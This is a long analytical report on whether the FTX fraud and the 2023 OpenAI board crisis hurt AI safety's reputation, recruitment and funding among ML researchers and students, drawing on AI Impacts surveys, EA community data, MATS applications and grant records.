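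Since 2016, AI Impacts has also shown respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and answers in 2022 were similar. But respondents in both rounds generally did not think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Researchers can agree with a safety advocate's argument without intending to act on it, so steady agreement in a survey is weak evidence that recruiting or joint research did not decline.

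### Other people's worries

AI Impacts asked how far "people's concerns" about AI's future risks come from misunderstanding the research. None of its other questions came closer to asking about the people who raise the alarm. In 2022, 59% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 55% in 2023.

Most ML researchers think that other people's fears of AI come largely from not understanding it, a result much less favorable to AI safety than the 70% who want more safety research. They already thought so before FTX collapsed, which fits the low opinion of AI safety that academics described in interviews. The share fell slightly in the year after the collapse, whereas a scandal that had made safety advocates look foolish should have raised it.

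The question received 671 answers in 2023. If about as many people answered it in 2022 as answered the question on priority, the interval around the four-point fall runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of three. A moderate increase in contempt for safety advocates is therefore unlikely, provided that such contempt would affect answers to this question.

Respondents might not have had effective altruism in mind when they answered, because the word "people" in the question could mean anyone. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public. By October 2023, the public had had access to ChatGPT for nearly a year, and famous computer scientists had signed open letters about the risk of extinction from AI. A researcher thinking of Geoffrey Hinton would answer differently from one thinking of a relative who knows about AI from films.

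### Who replies to AI Impacts

AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, is part of the community whose reputation is at issue, and that matters more for this question than for most. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund AI safety, paid for the 2022 and 2023 research. A researcher whom FTX had put off effective altruism might recognise the organisers and delete the invitation, and the sample would then be missing someone whose change of mind the survey needed to record.

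The response rate has fallen in every round, which could hide a drop in support for more safety research. As a rough calculation, suppose that 17% of researchers would have replied in 2023, as in 2022, if some had not turned against the organisers, and that none of those missing people wanted more safety research. Including them would lower support in 2023 from 70% to 62% (0.70 × 15/17), turning the two-point rise since 2022 into a six-point fall.

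AI Impacts wrote to more than three times as many people in 2023 as in 2022, and large mailings usually get lower response rates. The 2023 response rate of 15% was decent, since Grace and colleagues cite an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They kept the invitations vague about the subject, paid respondents $50 and checked whether people with particular views were over-represented. They found no sign of this that would affect the results much. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so people with a strong interest in the subject did not dominate the sample.

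These checks are good at detecting whether people obsessed with AI risk were more likely to respond, but less good at detecting whether people who dislike the organisers were less likely to, because AI Impacts has no record of what non-respondents thought of the organisation. The six-point figure is still useful as a limit, because even under unfavourable assumptions, a clear majority of ML researchers wanted more safety research a year after FTX collapsed.

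Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 survey think it probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. The survey covered people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and these companies publish less there than they used to. The OpenAI crisis threatened the jobs of people at one of these companies, so the survey taken after it is weakest on the group that had most reason to react.

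### Smaller surveys and interviews

Other studies add detail, but none compares researchers' views before and after the events. Grace and colleagues report that in a survey conducted in the months before FTX collapsed, 36% of 327 language processing researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Repeating that question in 2023 would have been valuable, because these are the researchers who have complained about newcomers from AI safety rediscovering published methods.

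Survey results can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. AI Impacts' respondents also worry more about other risks. In 2024, 83% saw substantial or extreme reason for concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, but only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Some of the 72% who want more safety research are probably thinking of deepfakes, and could still dismiss the kind of safety research that FTX and Open Philanthropy funded.

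In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that such risks are overstated. These figures add up to 121%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. A survey that asked only one of the questions would count these experts as either allies or opponents of safety advocates, depending on which question it asked.

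Field surveyed experts only once, so the results can't show whether more of them saw exaggeration after the two events than before. With 111 people, the 43% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The interviewers asked whether AI would take over AI research, how companies would behave if it did, and what governments should do. Twenty of the 25 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. People from the companies took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than the academics did.

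In these interviews, two years after the OpenAI crisis, researchers at the companies were willing to talk at length about an "intelligence explosion", a scenario made famous by Yudkowsky and Bostrom in which AI systems build ever better successors. All but two interviewees were comfortable discussing it. One company researcher defended the word "singularity" even "though it is mocked". Some stigma remains, but that word was an easy target for jokes long before Sam Bankman-Fried became well known.

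The sample leans towards people who are at ease with AI safety. The researchers invited 182 people to get 25 interviewees, and found ten of the 25 through personal recommendations and contacts made at MATS, a training programme funded largely by EA-aligned donors. An ML researcher who had decided after FTX to avoid that circle would have had little reason to spend an hour being interviewed by its members, and so was unlikely to be in the sample. The interviews are better evidence of how people already willing to discuss AI safety talk about it than of how ML researchers in general regard it.

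The newest poll is too small and too late to help much. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. But the poll took place nearly four years after the FTX collapse and nearly three years after the OpenAI crisis, so the researchers may have been reacting to more recent AI news.

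### Asking about the advocates

All of these surveys measure what researchers think about AI, its risks or research on those risks, and none of the results above measures whether they trust safety advocates. The flat 70% is therefore weak evidence that the advocates' reputation survived, because most of the ways a scandal could harm them would not change that figure. A researcher who had concluded that effective altruists were dishonest or incompetent might even want more public money for the field, to reduce its current donors' control over it.

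The figures would have moved if researchers judged the subject by its advocates, so the surveys are decent evidence that they mostly did not.

In June 2023, seven months after the FTX bankruptcy and five months before the OpenAI crisis, someone asked Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism about studies of how particular groups, such as ML researchers, saw effective altruism. West knew of no plans for one. A survey that summer would have come late for measuring the effect of FTX, though memories of earlier opinions were still fairly fresh. It would have supplied the missing baseline for the OpenAI crisis.

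Anyone who ran such a study now would need questions along these lines:

- How far do you trust each of the following to describe the risks of AI honestly: AI safety organisations, AI ethics researchers, AI companies, government institutes?
- How competent do you think each of them is?
- Had you heard of effective altruism before today? Which of these organisations do you connect with it?
- As far as you know, why did OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman in 2023?
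- Since 2022, have you turned down a grant, a joint paper, a job or an invitation because of who was behind it? Who was it, and what put you off?
- Would you mind if an AI safety organisation listed you on its website as a collaborator?

The first question needs comparison groups because trust in everyone connected with AI may have fallen. Honesty and competence need separate questions because FTX casts doubt mainly on safety advocates' honesty and the OpenAI crisis mainly on their competence. The question about Altman would show how many researchers still believe the story of an EA coup, and whether they are the ones who distrust safety advocates. The last two questions are about conduct, which can change even if researchers' answers about risk do not.

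Answers to the question "Did FTX lower your opinion of AI safety organisations?" would be hard to trust. People are bad at remembering what they used to think, and someone who has always found effective altruists irritating may sincerely blame FTX for their low opinion.

An experiment would avoid relying on memory. The organisers could describe the same research fellowship to all respondents, telling a random half that the funder is linked to EA and the other half that it is a government agency. Any difference in willingness to apply, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the funder's name. A survey with as many respondents as AI Impacts had in 2023 could probably detect a difference of about five points. To separate FTX's effect from an older dislike of EA, the organisers could also remind a random half of the sample about Bankman-Fried before they answer. This would measure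 how much a reminder of the fraud lowers willingness to apply today, which may be less than the fraud itself did in 2022, since some people will have forgotten it and others will have already made up their minds. Ideally, a university or polling firm would send the invitations, with no money from Coefficient Giving, so that the people who most dislike EA have no special reason to ignore them.

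## Recruiting: student surveys, EA membership and applications to AI safety programmes

Four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2022), warned in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that AI safety could lose people as well as money. He pointed out that EA had led many students at top universities in the US, Britain and the rest of Europe to work on AI, and warned that if the movement fell into disrepute, disillusionment "could dissuade talented students from entering the field".

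For the FTX fraud to reduce recruitment to AI safety, students would have had to hear about it, connect it with EA, think less of EA as a result, and then stay out of AI safety. Most students probably never made the connection. Many existing EA members did think less of the movement, and for about two years it attracted fewer newcomers. But applications to a leading AI safety training programme rose about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025, so if the scandal put some students off, other things attracted many more.

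### What students and the public had heard

Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism (EA), commissioned a survey of university students. Most had never heard of EA. The 233 who had were asked what they thought it meant, and where and when they first heard of it. Thirteen (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 3% to 9%, which is still low for a fraud that was in the news throughout the fieldwork.

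These questions probably missed some of the damage. A student who heard of EA from a friend in 2021 and stopped liking it in November 2022 could answer both questions truthfully without mentioning FTX. Asking students whether they had any concerns about EA would have been a better test.

In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA university groups, asked some of the groups' organisers how worried they were about their group's image. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

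The general public knew even less. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 US adults from April 2022, seven months before the collapse. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports no sign of a dramatic rise in awareness in further polls up to October 2023. It estimates that 3% of Americans had really heard of EA, or about 1% by a stricter test. In early 2023, about 99% of the people who knew of EA did not mention FTX.

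Surveys need strict tests of awareness because some people claim to recognise terms that don't exist. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, and 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Only 1–2% could explain EA even roughly.

The average American's opinion of EA has little bearing on recruitment, since hardly any Americans would have become AI safety researchers. In the 2025 survey, awareness of EA was highest among men, people aged 25 to 45, high earners and the highly educated, and it was higher among people who had attended certain elite universities than among other university attendees. These are roughly the people AI safety programmes hope to attract. But even at a selective university, most students may have no opinion of EA that could be damaged.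 In a large survey at New York University, 7.4% of students knew what EA was. Among the 8.8% who were extremely sympathetic to its ideas, only 14.5% had heard of it before.

Knowing about the fraud does seem to lower people's opinion of EA. Among the people in the 2025 survey who passed the strict test, those who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 for those who had not. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. However, the group was small, since at most about 56 of the 5,600 people surveyed (1%) passed the test. People who follow technology news closely may also dislike EA for other reasons. ML researchers are much more likely than the average American to have heard of both EA and FTX, so the result is a reason not to assume that the public's ignorance protected AI safety's standing with them.

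Although some people still remembered the scandal, 65–70% of those who knew of EA viewed it favourably in 2025, and 20–28% unfavourably. The share of US adults who had heard of FTX fell by three percentage points in well under a year, to 16%.

### Two readings of the survey of EA members

EA's own members, unlike most students, knew all about FTX. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities added questions about the collapse to its annual survey of the movement and sent them separately to people who had already completed it. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people:

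- Average satisfaction with the EA community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than members remembered it being at the start of November. The median fell from 8 to 7.
- 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders.
- 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly.
- 58% had new concerns about the organisations that run the movement, but only 25% about its principles.

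One reading is that EA came through the crisis fairly well. Members were still more satisfied than not, and most continued to trust the main organisations. Two thirds of those whose satisfaction fell lowered their score by one point. More members thought the community had responded well to the crisis (47%) than thought it had not (21%).

On a more severe reading, half a point is a large change, because people who are unhappy with a voluntary movement tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys, so average satisfaction rarely falls far below 7. The average also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Of the 951 members who gave both a current score and a remembered one, 43% were less satisfied than before the FTX collapse and 4% were more so.

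Remembered scores are not very reliable. A group of members who had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 just after the collapse remembered it a year later as 6.9. But scores given at the time also fell. *EA Survey 2022* gives an average of 7.26 for 2020 and 6.95 for people who answered after the collapse in 2022. A smaller survey of 398 members in the winter of 2023–24 found an average of 6.77.

The severe reading seems more accurate for recruitment into EA, mainly because of the 38%. Student groups and conferences depend on members who are happy to say they belong. People who no longer mention EA don't recruit for it, though they may still persuade a friend to work on AI safety. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 31% said they had stopped referring to EA while continuing to promote its ideas or projects.

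The milder reading fits AI safety better. Rethink Priorities found that members who gave more importance to longtermist causes, which include AI risk, had fewer concerns and were less reluctant to be associated with EA. Members who favoured causes such as global poverty were more troubled. The EA members most likely to take up AI safety were therefore among the least put off, even though Bankman-Fried had spent much of his money on their cause.

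The winter survey began on 11 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI, and 304 members gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community. Among them, 13% named the FTX fraud, by then more than a year old, as a very important reason, and only 4% named the OpenAI board crisis. Too much emphasis on AI and other long-term risks bothered 16%. Many members probably sympathised with the OpenAI directors, however, so their answers are weak evidence of how the dispute looked to an ML student with no connection to EA.

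### Fewer subscribers and pledges

Behaviour changed more than the surveys of students and the public might suggest. Several of the movement's public counts had grown for years before November 2022 and then stalled or fell:

| Measure | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the EA Newsletter | average gain of 289 a month from June 2020 | average loss of 153 a month from December 2022 to early September 2023 |
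| New pledges through Giving What We Can, whose main pledge is to donate 10% of one's income | rate in 2022 | about 70% lower in 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds, which makes grants on donors' behalf | year-on-year growth every month since 2017 | about 10% down on the year in early 2023 and 20% down in September |
| Active logged-in users of the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site | up 143% on the year in October 2022 | about level with the year before in August 2023 |

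FTX was not the only possible cause. Publicity for *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism published in the summer of 2022, brought EA unusual attention, some of which would have faded anyway. Visits to the movement's introductory web page fell in 2023 to their lowest level since 2017, but the decline had started in February 2022 and the book only interrupted it. EA had other scandals in early 2023, including an old offensive email by Nick Bostrom and revelations of sexual misconduct by a prominent member.

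The newsletter's subscriber numbers are the strongest evidence of an effect from FTX. They had grown in all but one month since mid-2020, long before the book, and began falling straight after the collapse. The number of donors to EA Funds changed just as abruptly. It usually rises between November and December because of Christmas and the end of the tax year. The rise averaged 36% over the previous five years but was only 6% in 2022.

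People also started looking up EA for different reasons. In early 2022, one of the 19 searches Google listed as most closely related to "effective altruism" was clearly hostile. In the summer of 2023, eight were clearly hostile, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those concerned FTX.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours did much better. It encourages people to spend their careers on problems such as AI risk, which makes it the part of EA closest to AI safety recruitment. Visits to its website, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for its advice dipped in the first half of 2023, but its figures as a whole showed no large or lasting fall.

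This could mean that people who no longer wanted to join EA were still interested in the careers it recommends. It could also be due to marketing, since 80,000 Hours advertised and believed its outreach team, with three full-time staff, was the largest of any EA organisation. ChatGPT also gave 80,000 Hours, which had warned about AI for years, an obvious source of new readers, but it gave people no new reason to pledge money to the poor. Whatever the reason, interest in working on AI risk did not fall by 70%, as pledges did.

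### The recovery since 2025

In February 2026 CEA reported that the number of people using its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. About 58,000 people took at least a first look at EA through CEA, up from 47,000. Attendance at the EA Global conferences, which admit people who are already fairly committed, rose from 2,294 to 2,943. *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* notes that the London conference was the largest yet, with 1,596 people. National groups also grew. At EA Netherlands, 87 people completed the introductory course, up from 36.

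Some of this growth came from CEA holding more events. It held nine of its smaller "EA Summit" events in 2025, up from three in 2024, and attendance at them rose from 409 to 1,095. Attendance at virtual events more than doubled, partly because CEA added a large one. By contrast, the number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by 1%, from 11,318 to 11,419.

But more events can't be the whole explanation. CEA's spending was almost flat on a like-for-like basis, and the newsletter was growing again, with nearly 64,000 subscribers by early 2026. *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026) also reports that pledges made at EA conferences rose by 76%, after adjusting for the smaller commitment in a trial pledge. Zach and Oscar are CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, so they are reporting on their own strategy. They think EA's reputation among the general public has at least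 stabilised, but probably for reasons that have little to do with CEA, such as the passing of time.

Growth of 25% in one year may only make up for earlier losses. In a hypothetical case where participation fell by 10% in both 2023 and 2024, a 25% rise in 2025 would bring it back to 101% of its 2022 level (0.9 × 0.9 × 1.25). EA would then have barely grown in three years, while public interest in AI increased enormously.

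The recovery seems to have continued in 2026, despite new political opposition. According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), EA suffered badly from the FTX collapse but was growing again by November 2026, and CEA's chief executive pointed to good attendance at a conference in New York the month before. A White House memo had accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and the investor and presidential adviser David Sacks blamed groups linked to it for pushing AI regulation. A student who avoids EA in late 2026 may therefore be reacting to American politics rather than to FTX.

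### Applications to AI safety programmes

Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs young researchers with mentors, had grown about twentyfold in three years. MATS had become almost as hard to get into as Harvard, which admits roughly one applicant in 25.

The three years began at about the time of the FTX collapse and included the OpenAI crisis. If Kahn's fear had come true on a large scale, a programme that depends on donors close to EA should have struggled to find applicants, and it has not. Some harm is still possible, since ChatGPT and better-paid jobs in the field could have attracted enough applicants to hide it. Applications could also have dipped in early 2023, or after Altman's return, and then risen even faster, which a single ratio would not show.

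A twentyfold increase in applications probably also exaggerates the increase in interested people. MATS was a young programme in 2022, so it started from a small base. As admission gets harder, people have more reason to reapply or to apply to several programmes at once, and language models have made applications quicker to write. Even if these factors inflated the increase fourfold, MATS would have about five times as many potential recruits as before.

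MATS has so many applicants that the number who enter the field through it depends on how many places it has. A modest loss of reputation would change who fills those places but not how many are filled. For example, if a programme has 100 places and a scandal puts off a random fifth of the 2,000 people interested in it, 1,600 still apply. The last place would then go to about the 125th best of the original 2,000 rather than the 100th, a difference few mentors would notice.

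Suppose instead that the scandal puts off 50 of the best 100 candidates, because they have excellent offers elsewhere and no need to risk an association with EA. Applications fall by only 2.5%, but half of the places go to people who would not otherwise have got in. Kahn's forecast was about "talented students", and losing a few dozen of the most talented would not show up in a total that was nearly tripling every year.

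Interest has surged similarly at universities. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard interpretability researcher, told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" and that "academia is not hurting for students". Doctoral students are closer than MATS applicants to the machine learning researchers this report is about, because many of them already publish at ML conferences. They also apply to university departments, which have no EA label, so people who distrust EA can study AI safety there.

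### Whether newcomers still arrive through EA

Kahn assumed that EA was the main way into AI safety. That was reasonable in 2022, but it is hard to reconcile with the sharp rise in MATS applications that followed while participation in EA shrank.

The share of applicants who come from EA can be estimated roughly. If s is EA's share of MATS applicants in 2022, and g is how many times more applicants EA supplies now than it did then, its share today is

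s × g / 20

If EA supplied 80% of applicants in 2022 and has since doubled the number it sends, its share would now be 8%. If it now sends five times as many, its share would be 20%. To supply even half of today's applicants, EA would have to send 12.5 times as many as in 2022. The movement has not grown by anything like that much, so a great many existing members would have had to turn to AI. Some certainly did, but most of the new applicants must have come by other routes, such as an ML degree, a job in software, or using ChatGPT and becoming worried.

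The people who get in may have closer links to EA than the average applicant, because hiring in the field relies heavily on personal connections. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited for his own team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. An ML graduate who distrusts EA may therefore have no trouble applying to a safety programme but find it harder to get a job afterwards without friends in the movement.

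Newcomers who have never been to an EA meeting often depend on EA money. The EA-aligned donors behind MATS also support ARENA, another programme that trains alignment researchers. Neither programme has effective altruism in its name, and applicants could easily be unaware of who funds them. The rise in applications is therefore good evidence that EA's troubles did not put people off AI safety, but weaker evidence that applicants have no objection to EA.

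Organisations with effective altruism in their names do report trouble recruiting. Zach and Oscar write that perceived damage to EA's reputation makes some potential recruits to their communications team nervous. One candidate told CEA that she had been reluctant to apply for any job that would put EA on her CV, but changed her mind after reading a satirical post about people who deny their connection with the movement. Researchers would probably worry less, because the employer's reputation is part of the work in a public relations job. Still, some candidates were nervous about joining CEA while MATS had many applicants, which fits the idea that people avoided the EA label more than they avoided AI safety.

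It also fits a simpler explanation. Interest in AI surged in 2023, while interest in global health and animal welfare, which EA also promotes, did not. EA would therefore have grown more slowly than AI safety even without the FTX collapse.

### Students and senior researchers

Most of this growth is among people early in their careers. Established ML researchers rarely apply for training programmes, so their opinion of safety advocates could have worsened after FTX or the OpenAI crisis without affecting the number of applications.

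Some senior academics did move into the field, and students were part of the reason. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described how language processing researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability, a subject popular with AI safety researchers that tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The paper drily lists the attractions as students who needed advisers, funders who needed people to give grants to, and free pizza.

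A professor who takes on an interpretability student for these reasons may not think any better of effective altruists, but is evidently not worried enough about being linked to them to turn down the student or the grant. This gradual shift from students to professors would be hard to explain if AI safety had become embarrassing in university departments after 2022.

Other established researchers stayed away for reasons that predate both events. Many of the best students and staff leave universities for AI companies, which pay far more and have the most powerful models. A computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the latest systems. These pressures affect all of ML, so when a university safety group can't hire an experienced researcher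 in 2025, the reason is probably a company's higher salary, and only rarely distaste for EA.

It is also easier to persuade ML researchers that AI safety matters than to recruit them to work on it. AI Impacts' survey respondents generally took the problem of controlling advanced AI seriously but saw no more value in working on it than on other problems. Researchers who hold that view have no reason to change fields, whatever they think of Bankman-Fried.

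Anecdotes about older professionals are mixed. In mid-2023 CEA's staff had heard claims that FTX had unusually alarmed people who work in policy, though at least one of them suspected that this was exaggerated. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at the New York conference in October 2026 that he had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause for EA, but had since decided that he was wrong and that the movement's work on AI safety was valuable. He had objected to the subject because he thought it far-fetched, and progress in AI has probably changed more minds like his than any scandal did. But people who still find EA off-putting do not go to its conferences, so reporters there are unlikely to meet them.

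### Lost money and lost reputation

The FTX collapse could have reduced recruitment even if nobody had thought less of EA, because FTX's money was gone. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times report that the FTX founder's companies and charities had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations connected with AI. The Future Fund pledged only about $160 million, so most of the total must have come from elsewhere, presumably mainly from the investment in Anthropic. Non-profits that relied on the pledges were in a much worse position than Anthropic, which had closed its funding round seven months before the bankruptcy.

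Cancelled grants mean fewer jobs and training places, and they make the remaining ones look less secure. A student choosing between a safety non-profit and an ordinary ML job in January 2023 had good reason to prefer the ordinary job, even if they completely trusted the non-profit's staff. Attendance at EA conferences is also hard to interpret as a sign of trust, because there was less money for travel in 2023 than in 2022.

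Newsletter subscriptions and giving pledges are better measures of reputation because neither requires a grant. Less money for outreach could mean fewer new subscribers, but the newsletter had grown steadily for more than a year and a half before the Future Fund existed, so the fund's disappearance probably doesn't explain the sudden losses. Lower trust is a more likely explanation, particularly for the pledge, because people who take it are expected to spend the rest of their careers relying on a movement's advice about where to give.

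EA's remaining donors distinguished between particular causes and the EA movement, much as its recruits did. In mid-2023, people who raised money for EA organisations reported that the loss of FTX's own donations was by far the biggest change. Apart from that loss, donations to particular causes had hardly suffered, while donations for building the EA movement had fallen mildly to moderately. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding the movement's growth because of FTX, and a few others deliberately gave more to fill the gap.

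## Grants, prizes and joint research

Grant records show very little sign that the two events turned ML researchers against EA-linked safety groups. If they had, some researchers should have refused grants or stopped working with those groups. But professors accepted EA-linked money for safety research after FTX collapsed, and competitions at NeurIPS, one of the main ML conferences, offered EA-funded prizes before and after the OpenAI crisis. Records of joint papers are less informative, because the main study of them compares AI safety with AI ethics rather than with the rest of ML.

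### What the Future Fund promised

By June 2022, four months after its launch, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The FTX Future Fund (2022) classed 76 of them, worth $20 million, as artificial intelligence. By the time of the collapse it had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Its commitments to ML research included:

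- $1.5 million to Cornell University, for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory
- up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students
- up to $250,000 for AI Impacts to repeat its survey of ML researchers
- $50,000 in prizes for a competition at NeurIPS 2022, in which contestants had to detect whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under certain unknown conditions
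- $30,000 in prizes at a workshop of ECCV, a computer vision conference, for papers on making models hard to fool, with a preference for work relevant to long-term threats
- more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students' summer projects, mostly in AI safety

The prizes were small, but they were aimed at people who would never have applied to an EA fund. Most of the other money was distributed through personal connections. The fund gave more than 100 people their own grantmaking budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved the grants they suggested within 72 hours. This "regranting" produced 60 of the 76 AI grants. The fund's staff had hoped that an open call for applications would also attract new people, but most of the applications they liked came from EA members or people already working in the fund's areas of interest.

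The academics who received Future Fund money were therefore friendlier to EA than most of their colleagues. If they later accepted money from another EA-linked donor, that is weak evidence about ML researchers who had never wanted EA money.

### Cancelled and replaced grants

The FTX collapse was hardest on people whose grants had not yet arrived. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, counted at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million for university-linked projects across all subjects. Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a promised $158,000, none of which had reached him by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left the next day. His departure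 did not necessarily make anyone at Cambridge think worse of AI safety.

Open Philanthropy tried to limit the damage by inviting applications from affected grantees in its own areas, including AI risk. Grantees could apply if their money had never arrived, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Through this call, Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on helping individual grantees change careers. It also gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Professor Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise.

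Goldstein's grant is better evidence than most. He is an established ML researcher who had just learned what can happen to a grant from an EA donor, and he and his university still accepted money from another one. However, he may have had no better offer, and three years of funding is a lot to give up over a mild dislike of the donor.

The NeurIPS prizes seem to have survived FTX's bankruptcy, which came 17 days before NeurIPS 2022 opened on 28 November. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that does technical research and tries to bring more people into the field. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant was mainly for a philosophy fellowship, but it also covered prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS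 2022 and a workshop on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately misleading inputs). The record does not mention FTX, but these two additions match the Future Fund's promises so closely that Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, probably took over the funding.

Levine's case is less clear. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records $342,645 for his work, less than a quarter of the $1.5 million the Future Fund had promised. The grant may have partly replaced the Future Fund's money or been unrelated to it, and it is uncertain how much of the $1.5 million reached Cornell.

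The summer course and the AI Impacts survey were planned for the summer of 2022, so FTX collapsed too late to stop them.

### Clawbacks and the Center for AI Safety

People who had already received their money might have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from 13 August 2022, and some claims can reach earlier payments. In February 2023 FTX's new management asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who did not. The announcement did not name the Future Fund. Two months later Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. He said that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and that many were going to "sit tight".

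The best-documented inquiry concerned CAIS. On 25 October 2023 the FTX estate asked a Delaware court for permission to subpoena the organisation. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* says the payments were made between May and September. The estate's lawyers said that CAIS had not voluntarily accounted for the money, despite a phone call in August and emails in early October. They wanted records of payments and agreements, and any communications with FTX's former executives.

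The request was for information, not repayment, and the complaint that CAIS was unresponsive came from its potential opponent in a lawsuit. It is unclear whether CAIS eventually returned any of the money.

CAIS did not run out of funds in the meantime. Good Ventures records $5,160,000 in general support to CAIS in the month FTX collapsed, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another $4,025,729 the following April. The grant that covered the NeurIPS prizes and a last one of $1,866,559 in October 2023 brought the year's total to about $12.5 million, nearly twice what FTX was known to have paid. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) calls the last payment an "exit grant", enough for roughly one year, but gives no reason for the exit. The estate filed its motion in the same month, which could be a coincidence. The OpenAI crisis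 cannot have been the reason, since it began in November.

*FTX examiner report*, a post on the EA Forum, relays the finding that the estate had clawed back about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. The post's author also knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received letters. The estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, except where a grantee had agreed to extend it, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

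For two years, anyone who had taken FTX money had a good legal reason not to discuss it. Both forum posts urge commenters to assume that FTX's lawyers will read what they write. A professor who removed mention of a Future Fund grant from a website in 2023 might have done so out of shame about EA or on a lawyer's advice. Some recipients were open about their funding. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, published a notice about its FTX funding on its website, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX*.

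### Refusals and new partnerships

One university researcher, a student in the US who asked not to be named, told Howcroft that they were trying to return an EA-linked grant of more than $150,000. This is weak evidence of what researchers thought of EA, because even a devoted effective altruist had reason to return money that might have belonged to defrauded customers and that the estate might have demanded. Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge did not answer Howcroft's questions, and their silence is equally ambiguous.

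No ML researcher seems to have publicly turned down money from Open Philanthropy, whose fortune came from Facebook, because of FTX or the OpenAI board. Such a refusal would be better evidence that AI safety had lost standing. But refusals are usually private, and researchers who distrust a donor can simply not apply, so dozens of cases could have gone unnoticed.

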